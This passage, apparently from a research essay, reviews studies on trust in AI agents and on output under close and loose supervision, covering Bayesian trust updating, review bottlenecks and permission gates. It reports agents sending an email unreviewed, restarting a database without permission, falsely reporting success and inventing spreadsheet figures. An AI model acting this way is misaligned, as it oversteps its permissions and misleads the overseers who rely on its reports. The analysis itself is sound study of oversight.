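All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to them first, although most considered the text adequate or good. One admitted having told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. In the scheduling task, the agent saved a file nobody had asked for, which surprised eight students even though the schedule was useful.

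Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and reached another person, rather than because the stakes were high. They planned the assignment check to have the highest stakes, yet trust stayed high. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their design can't isolate the cause. The email task also received the lowest rating for success, so the agent's weaker performance may explain part of the lower trust.

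Students distrusted the agent with only one kind of action and were happy to let it search files. Lee and See describe a similar result from process control, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in others that worked independently. Similarly, an engineer whose agent restarted a database without permission might still let it read logs. This makes sense if the problem is confined to restarts, but a false report of success gives the engineer reason to doubt every other report they accepted without checking.

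### How far one error should lower trust

Whether a sharp loss of trust is an overreaction depends on how much evidence the person had before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes it possible to work this out for an invented case. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of an agent's error rate and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After checking *n* results and finding *k* errors, the engineer's average estimate of the error rate is

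(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose the agent has reported 200 successful repairs and the engineer has verified them all. The estimated error rate is then 1/202, or about 0.5%. The next repair turns out to be a false success, which raises the estimate to 2/203, or about 1%.

After a clean record, one error roughly doubles the estimated error rate, even if the engineer started with a better opinion of the agent. If their initial confidence was equivalent to another 98 clean results, their estimate would rise from 0.33% to 0.66%. An engineer who abandons the agent over such a change is probably overreacting, unless they also learned something else from the error, such as how much damage one mistake can do.

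Suppose the engineer had verified only 20 of the 200 repairs and accepted the agent's reports on the other 180. Based on the 20 checks, the estimated error rate is 1/22, or about 4.5%, and after the error it rises to 2/23, or about 8.7%. But a busy engineer may well have counted all 200 reports as successes and believed that the error rate was 0.5%. The false report shows that the agent can claim success after failing, so the 180 unverified reports no longer count as evidence. The engineer's estimate then rises from 0.5% to 8.7%, nearly eighteen times as high.

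| What the engineer counted as successes | Estimate before the error | Estimate after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reports, all verified | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Only the 20 verified reports | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| All 200 reports, 20 of them verified | 0.5% | 8.7% |

A sharp loss of trust is reasonable in the last case, since most of the trust had no basis. For the shop's backup repairs, an agent stops being worth using at an error rate of about 3%, even with checks. An estimate of 1% therefore favours keeping the agent and checking its work, while estimates of 4.5% and 8.7% favour giving the work back to the engineer. The 4.5% estimate also means that the evidence never justified delegating the repairs.

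The calculation is harsh because it gives the unverified reports no weight, even though some errors come to light without a check. If half of all wrong repairs would have caused noticeable trouble by now, the 180 unverified repairs would count as about 90 verified ones, and the estimate after the error would be about 1.8%. How much weight the unverified reports deserve depends on the work, since a bad firewall rule may bring complaints within hours, but an empty backup causes no trouble until someone needs it.

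If the engineers find and remove the cause of the error, the error is weaker evidence about future repairs. If the same cause could have affected earlier repairs, they should check those before relying on any estimate.

By the same formula, the engineer who had checked everything should need another 201 verified successes to return to an estimate of 0.5%, and the one who had checked only 20 should need another 381. In experiments, people often regain trust much faster than that.

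### Apologies, explanations and visible safeguards

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an apology from a four-legged robot could restore the trust of 30 people. The robot fetched bricks in one task and counted them in another. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

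Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only in part. That seems sensible, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better next time. The study compared each person's ratings over time, so some of the recovery might have happened without an apology. An apology from a language model would mean even less, since the model can write one on request.

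Explanations have restored trust more strongly, though after a refusal to help rather than an error. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help for 30 seconds. Half the players learned only that the robot was busy, while the other half learned that it first had to help someone leave the building.

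| Trust on a scale of 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the explanation didn't soften the first reaction. It did help people recover afterwards, and their trust was almost back to where it had been by the end of the roughly 20-minute game. But this robot had a good reason to refuse and had made no mistake, whereas an agent that deletes a database by mistake can't justify the deletion by explaining it.

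Webb and colleagues also cite a recent review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations as ways to repair trust. In another experiment they cite, none of the four fully restored trust after a robot repeatedly let people down.

In operations, it matters more whether the recovered trust is deserved. In the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, an explanation raised reliance whether or not the aid was any good. An agent's explanation of its own error may also be wrong. An explanation is more useful if an engineer can test it. For example, if the agent says that the monitoring tool returned only half a day of data, the engineer can look at the tool's output and check whether the same thing happened before.

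A company might also hope to restore trust by showing that its safeguards caught the mistake. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with the roles reversed. In a simulated advice session, 157 people planned a term's courses with a human adviser. The adviser sometimes missed an invalid choice, and in some versions an AI assistant caught the error. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

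The adviser's errors lowered trust in the adviser. Having the AI assistant correct them did not significantly reduce that loss or raise trust in the assistant. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI monitored the session automatically, but the differences between versions could have arisen by chance.

If people react to agents in the same way, a gate that stops an agent from deleting a database will not make them trust the agent more. That would be reasonable, because the gate's success is evidence that the gate works, though it might still justify relying on the agent and the gate together. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, and to show operators how an automated system has performed in the past and under what conditions. A record of the agent's verified repairs, sorted by type of task, would show operators this better than an apology would.

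### Autonomy grows with experience

Users who stay with agents tend to give them more freedom. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users were about twice as likely as new users to let the agent run a session without approval prompts, but they also interrupted it more often. This suggests that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something looks wrong.

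Interrupting an agent works only if people can see that something is wrong. An engineer can stop an agent that keeps restarting the wrong service, but has no reason to stop one that totals only half the rows in a table without showing an error. Experience may therefore make people better at handling visible errors but no better at noticing silent ones.

These usage figures have the same survivorship problem as the survey, because only people who kept using the tool can become experienced users. People who trusted it more at the start, or had better luck with it, are more likely to reach their hundredth session, so the growth in autonomy could come partly from cautious users leaving.

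Mittal and colleagues cite another analysis by Anthropic, which found that the share of interactions where people delegated a task rose from 27% to 39% during 2025. These figures combine all users, and models improved and new users arrived over the same months, so the rise can't show how any one person's trust developed.

None of these studies followed operations engineers after they discovered that an agent had reported a false success. The laboratory participants lost at most a small bonus or some points in a game, and the Reddit users were mostly discussing their own projects. An engineer on call has colleagues who hear about the error, a manager who may change the rules, and perhaps no time to do the work by hand. The team could trust the agent much less and still rely on it just as much.

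Companies could observe the change in reliance themselves. Their systems may already record which diffs engineers opened, how long they took to approve commands and which tasks they gave to an agent. Comparing these records from the weeks before and after engineers discovered a silent error would show whether they check more, for how long, and whether they check only the kind of work that failed or everything the agent does.

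## Output with and without close supervision

An engineer who starts reviewing every diff after a serious error will get less work out of the agent. Close supervision may still be better than doing the work by hand or leaving the agent unsupervised. To find out, a researcher would randomly assign operations tasks to engineers working by hand, agents supervised by an engineer, and agents working alone. The researcher would count all the human time, including time spent reviewing and repairing bad results, and would keep inspecting the systems for months because some damage shows up late.

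Simpler measures, such as the mean time to resolve an incident, can mislead because an agent that falsely reports success appears to resolve incidents quickly. Operations teams track this number closely, and *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) examines whether an agent that works with runbooks, the written procedures for handling incidents, reduces it.

### Trials on operations work

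Most trials close to operations have tested AI as an assistant. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails reported by users. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate by Bono's measure. Part of the gain came from the agent putting the most likely threats first, which lets analysts find more per minute even if they read no faster.

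Bono found that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious. But the silent error in this work is a malicious email that the agent calls harmless, and the agent directs analysts' attention away from those emails.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) used a similar design with freelance administrators. Half had Microsoft's assistant, and the other half could use web searches and any other AI tools. Such a trial measures what one more assistant adds, which can help a company choose a product but provides little evidence about agents working alone.

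The largest time saving comes from Nissist, which researchers tried with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that Nissist cut mitigation time by 99% for simple incidents and 95% for hard ones. Mitigation stops the immediate harm but may leave the cause in place, and five incidents are too few to represent an operations team's work.

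*OpsAgent* (2025) reports that its system diagnosed 10,492 incidents at the computer maker Lenovo in 53 days with 84% accuracy. That leaves about 1,670 incidents without a correct diagnosis, or 31 a day. The accuracy figure doesn't measure how much time the correct diagnoses saved or what losses the others caused.

Trials comparing all three arrangements on live systems are hard to find. Most of the evidence on supervision comes from software development, where colleagues supervise by reviewing pull requests. This evidence applies only indirectly to live systems, because reviewers can reject a bad pull request before it does any harm.

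### The same tasks done by people and agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, came closer to the full comparison, though with office and programming tasks such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a web page. They gave the same 16 tasks to four agents and 48 freelancers, with three freelancers per task. A program checked the results at several stages.

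On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet.

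The savings shrink when people have to redo the agent's failed tasks. If the $2.39 agent failed 40% of the time, which is an assumed rate, and a person redid those tasks at the usual price, the average cost would be $12.31, about half the cost of using people throughout. This excludes the cost of identifying the wrong results.

Some of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for particular steps finished 24% faster than those who worked without it, while those who had it do the whole task took 18% longer, partly because they had to check and debug its work. The slowdown is weak evidence for delegating less, because only about three runs were fully automated. About a quarter of the 48 freelancers' runs involved AI, and a quarter of those involved full automation. Wang and colleagues also suspect that people who delegated everything knew less about the task. The agents ran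 on models from 2025 or earlier, so the gap in success rates is probably out of date.

In a small follow-up, Wang and colleagues divided up a data analysis task that one agent had failed because it couldn't find its way through the folders. A person collected the files and the agent did the analysis. Together they produced a correct result 69% faster than a person alone. The person helped by doing the step the agent couldn't do, not by watching it work.

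### METR's two trials

METR's trial from early 2025 is still the best-known evidence that AI can slow people down. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2025) was already concerned that people would conclude that AI tools were not useful in general.

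The first trial's result is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

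METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the trial lost the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

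Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten by 28%. If the developer withholds the last task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and struggled to say how long a task had taken them. An operations trial would have the same problem, but less trouble with selection, because engineers on call don't choose which incidents occur. They could still refuse to work without the agent, and that will become more likely the longer they have relied on one.

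### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

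Other changes at the company may have caused part of the increase. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more.

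The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest model, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 42% on average over the period. Two methods designed for staggered adoption gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. These two methods may underestimate the effect, because they treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as a general trend over time rather than a result of AI.

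The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, one of the AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request by the end.

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table converts the published percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests.

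| What happened to a pull request | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with a written comment grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Each person could apparently do only a fairly fixed amount of careful review. The company handled the rest through approvals without comment and AI reviewers, which went from looking at 19% of pull requests to 84% by the end. It also began to approve some changes automatically.

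The lighter review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But people undo a change only after noticing a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, so the study cannot show whether silent errors increased.

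The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Operations engineers often look after old systems, so the smaller figure may be more relevant to them. The company's conditions were also unusually favourable for using AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects.

### From code to software that people use

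A pull request is an intermediate step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI from lines of code to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

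They distinguish autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that complete an assigned task on their own. The two kinds of agent roughly correspond to close and loose supervision. The table gives the increase in a developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of their earlier output. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software that developers publish for others to use.

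| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 66% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The three columns add up to the paper's headline increases of about 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. Autonomous agents did most to increase pull requests, the point where a person usually has to take over. Demirer and colleagues give no separate figure for the agents' effect on releases because these agents can't publish releases. The study therefore can't show whether looser supervision led to more finished software.

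The most active quarter of developers gained less. Agents working alongside them raised their commits by 62%, and autonomous agents raised them by 7%. Among developers who worked alongside an agent, releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code, but by about 1% or less for users of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex, too little to distinguish from zero.

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and they may have done so at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this by applying their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker users' commits rose by 23% in the long run, so a similar increase among users of AI tools might have little to do with AI. A rise of that size could not explain the 109% increase for agents working alongside developers, but it makes the smaller figures less certain.

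The number of new apps rose in three of four large app marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps during the apps' first three months did not increase in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

The measures diverge because each step depends on work that AI has sped up less. Someone has to decide that a feature is worth having, review it, integrate it and release it, and customers have to want it. An agent can produce ten times as many lines without speeding up any of this work, and some of the extra lines may just be wordier code.

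An operations agent may run more commands, close more incidents and restore service sooner, but customers benefit only if the service stays up and its data are correct. Counting closed incidents, like counting pull requests, measures activity more than whether the software works.

#### How much free code can be worth

Demirer and colleagues summarise the falling percentages with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero, extra code is worthless without more human work.

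When the elasticity *σ* is below one, even unlimited code has a limited effect. If code accounts for a share *s* of the original cost and human effort elsewhere stays the same, the standard formula says that output can grow by a factor of at most

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)).

If writing code is half of the cost, free and unlimited code would at most double output with an elasticity of 0.5, and raise it by at most 26% with an elasticity of 0.25. To gain more, a company has to speed up the human steps or move people into them.

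### How review limits the gain

Moving people from doing the work to reviewing it helps, up to a point. Suppose an engineer needs *w* hours to do a repair by hand and *v* hours to check an agent's repair, and has to redo a share *q* of the agent's repairs. A finished repair then takes *v* + *qw* hours of human time on average, and the same engineers can finish

*w* / (*v* + *qw*)

times as many repairs as before. The agent's speed does not appear in the formula.

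For example, a team with 80 hours a week for repairs can complete 40 if each takes two hours by hand. If an agent makes the repairs and the team spends half an hour checking each one, the team can complete 160 when the agent is always right. If the team has to redo 20% of the agent's repairs by hand, it can complete 89, and if it has to redo 40%, about the failure rate of the best agents on Incident-Arena, it can complete 62. At 75%, the agent saves no time. Running more agents doesn't change these numbers.

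The limit is lower if only some engineers can do the checking. If only one senior engineer is allowed to approve production changes and has 20 hours a week for it, the team can complete at most 40 checked repairs a week, the same number as before it used the agent. The other engineers have more free time, but the team won't finish more repairs unless they learn to review or do some repairs by hand.

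An operations team also can't complete more repairs than it has faults. Software companies can usually think of another feature to build, but a team with 40 incidents a week still has 40 after it gets an agent. The team gains shorter outages and free hours, which a count of completed tasks wouldn't measure.

Waiting adds a further cost that hours of review do not capture. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and repairs arriving at random, the average time from submission to decision is

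*v* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's available time that reviews take up. With half-hour checks, an agent's repair waits and gets its decision in an hour on average when the reviewer is busy half the time. At 90% it takes five hours, and at 95% ten. A pull request can wait that long, but a repair to a broken checkout page can't. A reviewer for urgent repairs therefore needs plenty of idle time, which looks like waste to anyone who measures productivity by activity.

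Lenovo's system handled about 198 incidents a day. If engineers spent ten minutes checking each diagnosis, the checks would take 33 hours of work a day, not including repairs.

Teams under this kind of pressure can review less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from people who owned none of the code they were changing, and those contributions got faster approval and less scrutiny than even core members' work.

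*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in the public repositories of 224 organisations working on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific people probably caused it. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was reviewed less often than other contributors' even before agents were in use, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

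At that point, it is hard to tell supervised from unsupervised work in the records. A company that requires review of every change may still have agents that effectively work alone.

### Fewer interruptions during the work

A company can also supervise an agent less while it works and keep the review at the end. Anthropic's classifier gate does this by replacing most permission prompts. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise users of the gate complete about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't describe the comparison or say whether it adjusted for differences between users.

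The people who chose the gate may well have been more productive already. Someone who runs four agents at once has more reason to get rid of prompts than someone who uses an agent twice a week. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers even before they adopted it. If future gate users completed 25 pull requests a month before switching and everyone else completed 20, the comparison would show a 25% advantage even if the gate had no effect.

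The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because engineers who keep manual approval for production work may produce fewer but more valuable changes. In that case, the 25% figure would reflect differences in the kind of work as well as in the people doing it.

Anthropic could get better evidence from its own rollout. In August 2026, it made the gate the default for new sessions on its Team plan but left it optional for Enterprise customers for the time being. Comparing changes in output between the two plans, including for people who switched the gate off, would remove most of the self-selection. The comparison would still be weaker than a randomised trial because the plans have different customers. Anthropic would also need to count reverted changes and incidents to tell whether the extra pull requests were worth having.

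Even at face value, the figure is small compared with the increase in how long agents run. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and in the morning found three pull requests, which somebody then had to review. Nuro uses these overnight runs for work with a measurable goal, such as improving a test score, so the agent can tell whether a change has helped.

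OpenAI's figures show a similar contrast between how much its agents run and how independently they work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

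This doesn't mean that more than half of those tasks would have failed without help, because a researcher might have intervened to rescue a task or only because they had changed their mind about the format of a chart. The tasks were also AI research rather than operations, and OpenAI used another agent to judge whether they had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. To learn how many the agents could have completed alone, OpenAI would have to withhold help from a random sample of tasks where failure would do no damage, and compare the results with similar tasks where people could step in.
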